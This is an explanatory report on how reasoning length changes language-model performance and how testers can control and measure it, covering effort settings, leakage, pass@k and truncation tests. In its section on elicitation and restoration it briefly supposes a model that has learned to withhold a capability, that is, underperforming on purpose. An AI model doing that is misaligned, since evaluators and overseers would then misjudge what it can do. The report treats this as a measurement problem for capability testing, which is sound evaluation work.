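# How reasoning length changes which capabilities a language model uses

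## What reasoning length is and why it matters for testing models

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model can answer immediately, or it can first write out the steps that lead to its answer. Researchers call these steps the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the number of tokens in them is the reasoning length, which ranges from zero to many thousands. A longer trace can make the answers better or worse, even though it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training.

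In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash for the name of the 10th King of Nepal. With reasoning off, the model incorrectly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the ten kings and then correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. It had no web search in either run, so the name came from its parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its weights.

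Reasoning can also make a model's answer worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 how many games you have if you have a board game and a video game. They added irrelevant details, including a 13% probability that the games come from abroad and a friend's opinion that you probably own no more than 38 games and that the total is probably even. With reasoning off, the model correctly answered 2. When allowed to use up to 16,384 tokens for reasoning, it answered 26. In its reasoning, the model reached 2 early and returned to it more than once, but each time it went back to the percentages and treated their precision as a hint. It ended with 13 times 2, which is even and below 38.

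Overthinking is reasoning past the point where more tokens help. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call it harmful overthinking when the trace reaches the right answer but the final answer is wrong. They call it verbose overthinking when the answer stays right and the extra text only wastes tokens.

Comparing one reply with reasoning to one without it proves little about a model, because the software picks tokens partly at random and the next run might differ. A whole test is more informative if the tester looks at the results for each question as well as the average. *Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions into four groups: right only with reasoning, right only without it, right both ways and wrong both ways. Suppose that turning reasoning on moves ten questions in a hundred from wrong to right and ten others from right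 to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the model has solved a different set of problems. Some of these changes will be noise. If a model gets a question right half the time in either mode, it will be right in one mode and wrong in the other in half of all single-run comparisons.

Reasoning depth here means how much computation a model does before its final answer, and reasoning length is one imperfect measure of it. Someone who tests models needs to know which capabilities depend on reasoning length, how to measure reasoning depth, and how to choose a suitable amount of reasoning for a given test.

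### Why more tokens allow more computation

Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a fixed number of processing stages called layers. Each layer updates the list using the previous layer's output for that token and the tokens before it. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

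Information in a language model can move up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones, but it cannot move back down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains that a result computed in a high layer can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it out as a token. That token enters at the bottom layer on the next pass, and it is available at every later position. The paper describes the reasoning trace as a form of working memory.

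Finding the remainder when 17 × 24 is divided by 7 takes a multiplication and a division. A model that answers immediately has to do both in one pass through its layers. If it writes 408 first, it can read that number as input and use all its layers for the division.

The more tokens a model writes before answering, the longer its chain of dependent steps can be. If a model with 60 layers must give the answer as its first token, the longest chain between question and answer is 60 layers. A longer question does not lengthen that chain, because the network processes the question's tokens in parallel. If the model writes 1,000 tokens first, the chain can be about 60,000 layers long. That is the maximum, and a trace that repeats itself may use very little of it. For some classes of problem, researchers have proved precise limits on what a fixed number of layers can compute.

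None of this quite explains the King of Nepal example, since naming a king takes no long calculation. The more relevant benefit there seems to be that the model can reread related facts in its trace and use them in later passes. Studies of factual recall have tested this explanation, among others.

A few designs don't use a fixed number of layers per token. Looped models, the subject of *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), can pass a token through the same layers several times. Korbak and colleagues also point to models that carry out intermediate reasoning in lists of numbers rather than words. For such models, a count of written tokens leaves out part of the computation.

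### Prompted reasoning, reasoning models and switches

Early on, researchers got longer traces by prompting for them. Chain-of-thought prompting became widely known in 2022 through papers by Wei and colleagues, who showed the model worked examples, and by Kojima and colleagues, who told it to think step by step. Adding a single sentence to the prompt could be enough. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a version of GPT-3 puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the end of each prompt.

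Developers have since trained models to produce a long trace before answering. These are called reasoning models, and they include OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a trace and an answer, the training program scores the answer, and an update makes whatever led to a high score more likely. In the basic form of this training, nobody grades the trace itself. Korbak and colleagues contrast this with a prompted trace from an ordinary model, which training has shaped to look helpful, like any other output. Through training, a reasoning model also learns its own habits about how long to reason, which matters to testers. Many developers offer an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, which influences the length without fixing it.

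*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) uses the name hybrid thinking for an interface in which the user switches one model between an extended reasoning mode and a direct-answer mode by adding a control token to the query. Other hybrid models use a software setting instead. The weights are identical in both modes, so a tester can change the reasoning length without changing the weights. If a tester instead compares a reasoning model with the ordinary model its developer trained it from, both change, and the tester cannot tell which one caused a difference in results. Gekhman and colleagues chose hybrid models to hold parametric knowledge constant.

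A model can still reason in its visible reply when reasoning is off. In the board-game example, Claude Opus 4 with reasoning off wrote several lines of working before it answered 2. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports traces of dozens of steps from models in their non-thinking mode. The board-game example therefore compared a little reasoning with a lot, and the short reply did not test what the model can do in one forward pass.

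A stricter test has to block the visible working too. The post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* does this for mathematics problems by instructing the model to answer immediately, with "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number". Where the developer's interface allows it, the experimenter also starts the model's reply with "Answer:", so that the answer has to come next. The number may still take more than one token, but this leaves no room for working.

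### Scaffolds, and serial and parallel compute

A model on its own only produces text. For longer tasks, testers place it in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory, repeated turns or several attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold used at the UK's AI Security Institute. On programming tasks, this scaffold lets the model run commands and Python code and returns the output. When the conversation grows too long, it replaces the earlier turns with a summary written by the model. It also lets the model submit an answer, keep working and submit another.

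When a model uses a scaffold, the reasoning trace before a single reply is only part of the computation that goes into a task. Command output, summaries and failed submissions also use tokens, and the model can build on any of them later.

Testers can also divide the same number of tokens in different ways. With 100,000 tokens, they might allow one attempt of 100,000 (serial compute) or ten separate attempts of 10,000 (parallel compute). In a serial attempt, a late token can depend on everything before it, including a mistake that the model has since noticed. Parallel attempts each start fresh, which helps when the first approach was a bad one, but adding more of them doesn't make any single chain of steps longer. Someone or something also has to pick the right answer out of the ten.

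### What a model can do and what one test shows

A test score applies to a model with a particular prompt, reasoning length, token budget and perhaps scaffold. If the model succeeds, and the answer was neither a lucky guess nor available in the prompt, it has the capability under those conditions. Failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the capability or, as McFadyen and colleagues warn, may have run out of tokens before it finished.

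A model may also have the relevant knowledge and not apply it. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres from home, some models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls errors of this type "a failure of elicitation, not competence", on the grounds that models often show the missing common sense when asked for it without the misleading task.

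Elicitation is any procedure meant to make a model perform as well as it can. Better prompts, longer reasoning, tools and repeated attempts all count, and a small amount of further training can too. The line between eliciting a capability and supplying one is blurred, but a prompt that contains the answer, or training that teaches the skill from scratch, supplies the capability and so doesn't show whether the model already had it. Even good elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since another procedure might have produced better performance.

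Restoration means eliciting a capability that a model once showed, or still holds, but no longer displays by default. The model may have stopped displaying it after training for another purpose, or may have learned to withhold it. A claim of restoration needs evidence that the capability was there before, and differences in reasoning length can easily make that evidence misleading. Suppose an older version of a model solved 70 problems out of 100 with long reasoning, and an updated version solves 40 when it answers at once. The update may have damaged the capability, or the updated model may be as good as the old one and score lower only because it answered without reasoning first. To tell which, the tester has to run both versions in the same short condition, with little or no reasoning, and in the same long condition, with extended reasoning.

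### Counting success over several attempts

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, testers often ask whether it can reach the right answer at all within several tries. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For each question the tester draws n answers, with n at least as large as k, and counts the number c that are correct. The estimate is

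pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts every possible group of k answers from the n, and the numerator counts the groups in which all k are wrong. Their ratio is the share of groups that fail, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one success. If fewer than k answers are wrong, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1. The score for a whole test is the average over its questions.

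Suppose a model answers a question ten times and is right twice, and the tester wants pass@5, the chance that at least one of five answers is right. There are C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. A simpler formula uses the success rate of 0.2 and gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. This is equivalent to putting each answer back after drawing it, so the same wrong answer could be drawn twice. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average.

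The same ten answers score very differently on other measures. Pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is 0.2. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) also reports consistency, the share of questions a model gets right in all ten runs, and this question would count as a failure. Pass@k suits a study of what a model is able to solve. But as Chen and colleagues note, it amounts to letting an oracle pick the best of the k answers, and a user who sees one reply has no such oracle.

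Guessing also raises pass@5. Random guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question give a pass@5 of 0.76, almost the same as in the worked case, so the measure is much more informative on open-ended questions.

Comparing a short and a long condition at the same k gives the long condition more compute. Five attempts of 10,000 tokens each use as many tokens as 500 direct answers of 100 tokens each. Comparing pass@5 in both conditions therefore equalises the number of attempts but not the number of generated tokens. Equalising tokens means comparing pass@5 in the long condition with pass@500 in the short one, which can favour a different condition.

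## Setting up a short-reasoning and a long-reasoning condition

To compare reasoning lengths, a tester needs two runs of the same model that differ in how much it reasons and in as little else as possible. Most reasoning models write their reasoning trace in a separate block before the visible reply. Some controls affect only the block, some only the reply, and some both, so setting up a condition usually takes more than one control.

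### What each control fixes

A reasoning switch controls whether the model writes a reasoning block. It does not control how long that block is when reasoning is on, or how much step-by-step work the model writes in its visible reply when reasoning is off.

If a model's weights are open, a tester can turn off its reasoning without a built-in switch by inserting an empty reasoning block before the model starts to write. *HYPERTHINK* (Kim, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one way to get a non-thinking mode from a reasoning model. If empty blocks were rare in training, some of the drop in the model's score may come from the unfamiliar format rather than the lack of reasoning.

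An answer-only format removes the working from the visible reply but does not affect the reasoning block if one is enabled. The strictest short-reasoning condition therefore uses an answer-only format with the reasoning block absent or empty.

An effort setting fixes neither a minimum nor a maximum reasoning length. A token budget fixes only the maximum, and the model can stop well short of it. On Claude models the max_tokens limit is strict, but according to Anthropic's *Thinking* it covers the trace and the reply together. If the trace uses it all, the model never answers, and a careless scorer will count the unfinished attempt as wrong. Some older Claude models accept a separate budget for the trace, but Claude Fable 5 and its successors reject it, and Anthropic offers no direct replacement.

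Testers who control text generation can force a reasoning length. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes budget forcing, a 2025 method in which the software stops the model from ending its trace and adds the word "Wait" so that the model continues. This sets a minimum length. To set a maximum, the software can close the reasoning block after a set number of tokens and let the model answer from what it has. Neither method controls what the model writes, so it may fill the extra tokens by restating its answer. A trace cut off mid-calculation also differs from one the model would have kept short.

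### What the late-2026 models allow

Several of the strongest models have no switch for turning reasoning on or off. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Google's guide to its Gemini models and, for GPT-6.2 Astra, its entry in the software directory TrustList.

| Model | Can the tester turn reasoning off? | Effort levels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | low, medium, high (default), xhigh, max |
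| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | the same five, default medium |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only the reasoning before the reply, at high effort or below | the same five, default high |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high effort or below | the same five, default medium |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No | include high, xhigh and max |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | low, medium, high, xhigh, max |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | none, low, medium (default), high, xhigh, max |
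| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | low, medium, high (default) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not with certainty | minimal, low, medium, high (default) |

The "minimal" level on Gemini 3 Flash usually means no reasoning, but Google's *Gemini が考えています*, the Japanese edition of the guide, warns that this level does not guarantee it. Google recommends the same control for Gemini 3 and later models, which should include Gemini 4. However, the levels vary by model, and Vercel, which runs a service that passes requests to many developers' models, advises against inferring a new Gemini model's levels from those of an older generation.

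With Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, a tester can compare less reasoning with more but cannot run a condition without hidden reasoning. The earlier Claude Fable 5 may allow a workaround because it accepts forced tool calls, which Claude Fable 5.2 does not. According to Anthropic's documentation, a response with a forced tool call starts with the call and has no reasoning block, so a tool whose only input is the final answer would give something close to an answer-only condition. A tester could also use a smaller model that still lets users turn reasoning off, but the result would then apply to the smaller model.

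Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe their effort settings as rough guidance to the model. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Claude still reasons at low effort when a problem is hard enough. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says the setting "guides the model on how much to think". Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes its levels as relative guidelines.

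Raising effort in a scaffold can change the model's behaviour as well as the length of its reasoning. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that a higher setting in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, makes the model read more files, check more of its work and go further before asking the user. If a model has a switch that turns reasoning on or off, it is cleaner to use that and keep effort the same in both conditions. On Claude Haiku 5.5, effort can then be set no higher than high, because the model rejects requests to turn reasoning off at the two levels above that.

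The same effort label can also stand for different amounts of reasoning in different model versions. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) asked for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle at several effort settings. The drawing cost 18.37 cents on GPT-6 Astra and 11.55 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra at high effort, and 63.21 and 88.71 cents at max effort. Output cost $50 per million tokens on the older model and $40 on the newer one. If nearly all the cost was output, the newer model used about a fifth fewer tokens at high effort (2,900 against 3,700) and about three-quarters more at max (22,200 against 12,600). These are single runs, so the exact ratios mean little, but the differences are a good reason to measure token use separately for each version.

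### Keeping the weights the same

If a model has no switch for reasoning, using a different model as the short condition can greatly overstate the effect of reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight hybrid model from Alibaba, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. It scored 92.8% with reasoning on and 82.9% with reasoning off, a gain of about 10 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size without a reasoning mode, scored 59.9%. If that model had been the short condition, reasoning would have appeared to add about 33 points, but 23 of them would have come from changing the model.

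Wang and colleagues also trained three models from the same 7-billion-parameter starting point, each on 80,000 examples. One was trained only on examples with reasoning, one only on direct answers and one on a mixture. On MATH500, the reasoning-only model scored 86.7% and the direct-answer model scored 53.1%, a gap of 34 points. The mixed model scored 86.1% in its reasoning mode and 77.4% in its direct-answer mode, a gap of 9 points.

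The smaller figure isn't simply the right one, however, because the mixed model's short condition was not very short. With reasoning off, it wrote 2,971 tokens per answer, compared with 430 for the model trained only on direct answers. Using the same weights for both conditions avoids comparing two different models, but the tester still has to check how long the answers are with reasoning off. Sharing weights also doesn't rule out that training favoured the reasoning mode, which studies of factual recall have to control for separately.

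### Reasoning in the visible answer

Wang and colleagues call this problem leakage. To see how common it is, they ran three sizes of Qwen3 in both modes and had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, classify each output as having no reasoning, reasoning inside the block, or reasoning in the visible reply after an empty block. Besides MATH500, they used AIME24, from a hard American school mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

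| Test | Model | Average tokens, reasoning on | Average tokens, reasoning off | Reasoning-off replies with visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen3-4B | 4,750 | 969 | 100% |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B | 4,419 | 1,044 | 92% |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-14B | 4,468 | 885 | 98% |
| AIME24 | Qwen3-4B | 11,410 | 5,022 | 94% |
| AIME24 | Qwen3-8B | 11,578 | 4,677 | 98% |
| AIME24 | Qwen3-14B | 11,341 | 4,013 | 98% |
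| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-4B | 7,615 | 1,504 | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-8B | 7,481 | 1,245 | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-14B | 7,246 | 1,294 | 98% |

With reasoning off, outputs were still about a fifth as long as with it on for MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond, and about two-fifths as long for AIME24. But turning reasoning off removed nearly all of the second-guessing. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B used words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" 83,703 times with reasoning on and 646 times with it off. The older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, included for comparison, never used them.

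The prompt may account for some of this visible working, since the example that Wang and colleagues print tells the model to reason step by step even with reasoning off. The judge's verdicts also cover only Qwen3, and an ordinary model that uses 703 tokens on a MATH500 problem is probably showing its steps too. The results do establish that turning reasoning off, without also demanding a bare answer, gives a medium-length condition.

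The amount of leakage depends on training. Wang and colleagues found less leakage when the training set was larger, when more of it consisted of direct answers, when the two modes had different questions, and when the model learned reasoning before training on the mixture. Combining these choices cut the average length of MATH500 answers with reasoning off from 1,085 to 585 tokens while maintaining accuracy in both modes.

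*Path-Lock Expert*, a later attempt by much the same team, changes the architecture. Each Transformer layer has an attention part, which gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Path-Lock Expert has two copies of the feed-forward part, one per mode, and the control token in the prompt selects one copy for the whole response. The modes share everything else. On AIME24 with reasoning off, a version built from Qwen3-4B averaged 4,101 output tokens, compared with 8,665 for a standard model trained on the same data. It used words like "wait" 0.35 times per answer, down from 6.01, and its accuracy was 44.7%, up from 35.3%.

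An answer of 4,101 tokens is still much longer than a direct answer. With Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model, the new design made AIME24 answers longer (1,329 tokens against 1,037) but much more accurate. The design also removes the main advantage of a hybrid model for testers, which is that both modes run on identical weights.

The same paper reports that the released Qwen3-4B averaged 12,506 tokens on AIME24 with reasoning off, while Wang and colleagues had measured 5,022. A length measured in one test set-up evidently can't be assumed to hold in another. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has no reasoning mode, averaged 9,932 tokens on the same problems, so a model's label isn't a reliable guide to its output length either.

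### How the context and the first word change the length

Even with every setting fixed, the text around a question can change how long the model reasons about it. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models the same questions alone and in three other contexts: after a long passage of Shakespeare, as the second turn of a conversation that began with an unrelated problem, and in the same prompt as another problem.

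On GPQA-Diamond, the earlier turn shortened the traces by 58% to 74%, depending on the model. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's traces shortened the most, from 12,927 tokens to 3,334, and its accuracy barely changed (89.6% to 88.7%). The Shakespeare passage shortened traces by 14% to 66% across GPQA-Diamond and a set of olympiad mathematics problems. It reduced gpt-oss-120b's accuracy the most, from 78.3% to 57.6% on GPQA-Diamond. Only Kimi K2 Thinking reasoned longer in any condition, and only slightly, on the olympiad problems after an earlier turn.

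The models mostly cut back on checking and didn't seem to be confused by the extra text. In Qwen3-32B's traces on MATH500, the first candidate answer came only 12% sooner with the Shakespeare passage, but the reasoning after it was 36% shorter. Rodionov and colleagues also removed the last 64 tokens from traces written with extra context and had the model write them again. The model ended the trace within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no extra text in the prompt, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of extra text.

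Context can change the contrast between the two conditions because it does not affect them equally. On MATH500, the passage shortened Qwen3.5-27B's traces by 53% with reasoning on and its replies by 19% with reasoning off. This reduced the traces from 4.8 times the length of the replies to 2.8 times. A long system prompt, a set of worked examples or a batch of questions in one conversation could narrow the contrast in the same way.

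The first word of the trace also affects its length. Liu and colleagues studied three small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the traces mostly open with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and those that open with "Okay" or "Alright" are much longer. The difference remains when the experimenters choose the opening word for each question, so question difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

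In a stricter test, the researchers replaced only the first token of a trace, kept the next 199 fixed and let the model continue. For the smallest model, changing the first token of a long trace to "To" cut the remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419, and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.3%. Changing the first token of a short trace to "Okay" raised the remainder from 48 tokens to 510, and accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.4%. A tester who writes the start of the model's trace, or whose instructions change how it opens, may therefore change the reasoning length by accident.

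### Assigned and self-chosen length

A tester can assign reasoning length by choosing a condition for each question in advance, or let the model reason freely and sort the results by length afterwards. Many current systems choose their own reasoning length, including Claude, which according to Anthropic decides whether to reason on a request and how much.

The trouble with self-chosen length is that models tend to reason longer on harder questions. Suppose a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and reasons briefly on most of the easy ones and at length on most of the hard ones:

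| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 81 of 90 right (90%) | 10 of 10 right (100%) |
| Hard questions | 2 of 10 right (20%) | 45 of 90 right (50%) |
| All questions | 83 of 100 right (83%) | 55 of 100 right (55%) |

Long reasoning helps on both kinds of question, even though the bottom row shows it scoring 28 points lower overall. If the tester assigned short reasoning to all 200 questions and the rates held, the model would get 90 easy and 20 hard ones right, or 55%. With long reasoning assigned to all 200, it would get 100 easy and 50 hard ones right, or 75%, a gain of 20 points.

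Sorting the questions by difficulty only partly solves the problem. If a model answers one question ten times, the longest traces may be those where it made an early mistake and used thousands of tokens trying to recover. Their low accuracy would then be due to the mistake, not the length. Anyone claiming that longer reasoning lowers accuracy has to account for this, most directly by assigning the length.

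Effort settings and budgets only partly control reasoning length, which still varies between runs under the same setting. The safe comparison is between all runs under one setting and all runs under the other, regardless of trace length.

### Checking that the conditions worked

A few checks on a pilot run will catch most failures:

- **Was the reasoning block there?** If a tester switches reasoning on or off partway through a Claude tool-use turn, the interface silently disables it and returns no error. Many Claude models also return the block with its text hidden by default, so the tester should look for the block itself and not for readable text.
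- **Did the requested setting reach the model?** Vercel notes that its shared effort scale can differ from Gemini's own levels. The record should include the exact model version, the effort level and any service in between.
- **Did the short condition contain working?** Reading a few dozen replies will show it. In an answer-only condition, even the longest reply should be only as long as an answer.
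- **Was the long condition longer on each question?** An average can hide many easy questions on which the model skipped the trace, and on those the two conditions are nearly the same.
- **How many attempts ran out of tokens?** These need their own count, separate from wrong answers.
- **Did the context match?** Each question should have a fresh conversation and the same surrounding text in both conditions.

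It also helps to include some problems, such as multiplying two long numbers, that the model can solve with reasoning but almost never when it answers directly. If it solves them in the short condition, it is probably reasoning in text that the tester hasn't checked.

When a check fails on some of the questions, the tester should correct the setting and rerun the whole condition. Dropping the questions where the model reasoned too much or too little would reintroduce difficulty as a confound, because those questions are unlikely to be a random sample.

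## Measuring how much reasoning took place

To compare the short and long conditions, the tester needs to measure how much reasoning each one contained. The usual measure is the number of tokens in the trace. Researchers have also tried to estimate the fewest tokens that would have been enough, to find the point in a trace where the answer stops changing, and to measure how much work the model's layers did on each token. These measures can give very different results for the same run.

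### Tokens generated

Counting tokens requires no access to the model's internals. Developers bill by the token, so the count is usually available even when they hide the reasoning trace. In a scaffold, the count has to cover every turn, not only the last reply.

The token count sets an upper limit on the length of the chain of steps, but it doesn't show how much of the text was necessary. *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares GPT-4o-mini's solutions to simple word problems with the shortest found using OpenAI's stronger o3. GPT-4o-mini used 148 tokens on a problem about marbles and 181 on one about a discount, while the shortest o3 solutions used 35 and 46. Counts from different model families are also hard to compare, because each family divides text into tokens in its own way.

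A high token count doesn't indicate a good answer either. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) proposed a measure based on changes in the model's internal state. They found that token count was still a competitive predictor of correctness, with shorter traces more often correct. This pattern is expected when models choose their own reasoning length.

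### The fewest tokens that suffice

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tried to measure how much reasoning a question requires, rather than how much a model writes. They used 31 prompts that led models to write responses of different lengths, such as "Be concise", "Only use numbers or equations" and various word limits. For each question, they looked for a threshold length, which they call its token complexity. The model should answer correctly if and only if its response is at least that long.

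On one MATH500 question, the threshold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 53 tokens, and only 2 of the 31 prompts broke the rule. Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, thresholds matched about 90% to 97% of the outcomes. Some of that agreement comes from the method, because Lee and colleagues fitted each threshold to the same outcomes they scored it on, and a question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong fits perfectly. The models were also ordinary ones from 2024 whose responses averaged a few hundred tokens. A single threshold cannot describe the board-game question, which Claude Opus 4 got right with a short reply and wrong with a long trace.

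*TRiMS* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) samples many traces from a reasoning model on one problem and records the length of the shortest correct one. This length falls with more samples, and the paper calls the value it approaches the minimal sufficient length. A good estimate of that value takes 256 to 512 samples per problem.

This definition of minimal sufficient length counts lucky guesses. Suppose a model skips its reasoning in 2% of samples and guesses among four options. About ten of 512 samples will be guesses, two or three of those will probably be right, and the minimal sufficient length will be near zero. A safer measure is the shortest length at which the model answers correctly in most attempts.

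Bian and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to favour short correct traces. Its average length on AIME24 fell from 12,303 tokens to 2,197, while its accuracy barely changed (29.2% before, 29.8% after). Most of the original text was evidently avoidable, but the training changed the weights, so this result doesn't prove that the original model could have reached similar accuracy with 2,197 tokens.

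For a few problems, mathematicians can prove a minimum number of reasoning tokens. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) does this for a simplified model of a Transformer in which only a fixed amount of information can pass from the earlier part of the input to the later part. To decide which of two symbols is more common in a list, or whether a path connects two points in a network, this model needs a number of reasoning tokens that grows at least in proportion to the size of the input. The proofs do not give a number of tokens for any real model, but they imply that no fixed token budget is enough for every size of such a problem.

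### The point where the answer stops changing

A truncation test cuts a trace short and makes the model answer from what it has written so far. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the model finish its trace, then split the trace into sentences. They give the model the question and the first sentence, add the marker that ends the reasoning block and the opening words of an answer, and record how the model completes the answer. They repeat this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on, and once with no reasoning. The text before each cut has to match the original trace exactly, a condition that *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls prefix-preserving.

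Suppose a trace has ten sentences of 100 tokens each and the final answer is 15. With no reasoning the model answers 12, and cutting the trace after each sentence in turn gives 12, 15, 15, 12, 12, 15, 15, 15, 15 and 15. The last change comes at sentence 6, so by the method of Datta and colleagues, 400 of the 1,000 tokens came after the answer had settled. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) expresses the same result as a convergence ratio, here 0.6. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) instead counts from the first time the trial answer matches the final one, which is sentence 2, so 800 tokens would be surplus. Across its five models, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens were surplus by this looser definition.

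Brief reversals like the one in sentences 4 and 5 are common. Datta and colleagues found about three per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions, so they also report results that ignore any new answer until it has lasted several sentences.

How early the answer settles depends heavily on the task. When Qwen3-8B had to choose one tool from a list, its answer never changed in 97% of cases. On multiple-choice questions it never changed in 51%, and on numerical mathematics problems in 21%. The paper's main result, that answers change in only 32% of queries, is an average across all these tasks for the smaller Qwen3-4B. On three harder benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the answer last changed.

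The test can also show what a higher effort setting adds. On the numerical problems, moving GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, from medium to high effort raised the number of tokens after the last change in the answer from 307 to 824. At least some of the extra length therefore came after the answer had stopped changing.

Some of that text is still useful. When a model checks its answer and the check succeeds, the answer stays the same, but it might have changed if the check had failed. The forced answers are also a little artificial. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers record the most probable option even when the model has barely started reasoning, and with four options some early matches will happen by chance.

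A simpler version of the test cuts each trace at a fixed fraction. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) keeps the first 75%, 50% or 25%. At 75%, accuracy was almost unchanged. At 25%, nearly half of the originally correct answers stayed correct. Some answers that had been wrong became correct when the trace was shortened.

To run a truncation test, the tester must be able to read, cut and continue the model's trace, which usually requires open weights. Datta and colleagues didn't test very large models or very long traces.

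### Reading predictions off the layers

A language model normally converts its last layer's output into a prediction. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the output of every earlier layer. *PatchLens* (2026) describes each result as the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use the logit lens to calculate what they call the deep-thinking ratio. Their premise is that a token needed more computation if its prediction was still changing in the late layers. The calculation for each generated token goes as follows:

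1. Use the logit lens after every layer to get a probability for each token in the vocabulary.
2. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each layer's probabilities and those of the final layer.
3. Find the first layer at which the divergence is 0.5 or less. The token settles there.
4. Count the token as a deep-thinking token if it settles in the last 15% of layers.

The ratio is the number of deep-thinking tokens divided by the number of all generated tokens. The divergence between two sets of probabilities P and Q is

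JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no token in common.

In a model with 36 layers, such as GPT-OSS-120B, the cut-off is 0.85 × 36 = 30.6, rounded up to 31. A token therefore counts if it settles in layers 31 to 36. Three invented tokens show how this works:

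| Token | Divergence from the final layer | Settles at layer | Deep-thinking token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | Above 0.5 up to layer 8, then 0.3 | 9 | No |
| "13", after an equals sign | Above 0.5 up to layer 32, then 0.4 | 33 | Yes |
| "so" | 0.45 at layer 12, above 0.5 again from layer 15 to layer 32 | 12 | No |

If 38 tokens in a 200-token response settle late, as the "13" does, the ratio is 0.19. The first two rows follow the pattern Chen and colleagues show for a real answer, in which words such as "and" settle early and tokens after an operator or equals sign settle late.

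The third row shows a weakness of the method, which uses the first crossing of the threshold and ignores any later change of prediction. The threshold is also loose. Suppose the final layer gives "13" a probability of 0.9 and "12" a probability of 0.1, while an earlier layer gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is about 0.40, so the token counts as settled at a layer where "12", the wrong number, is still four times as likely as "13".

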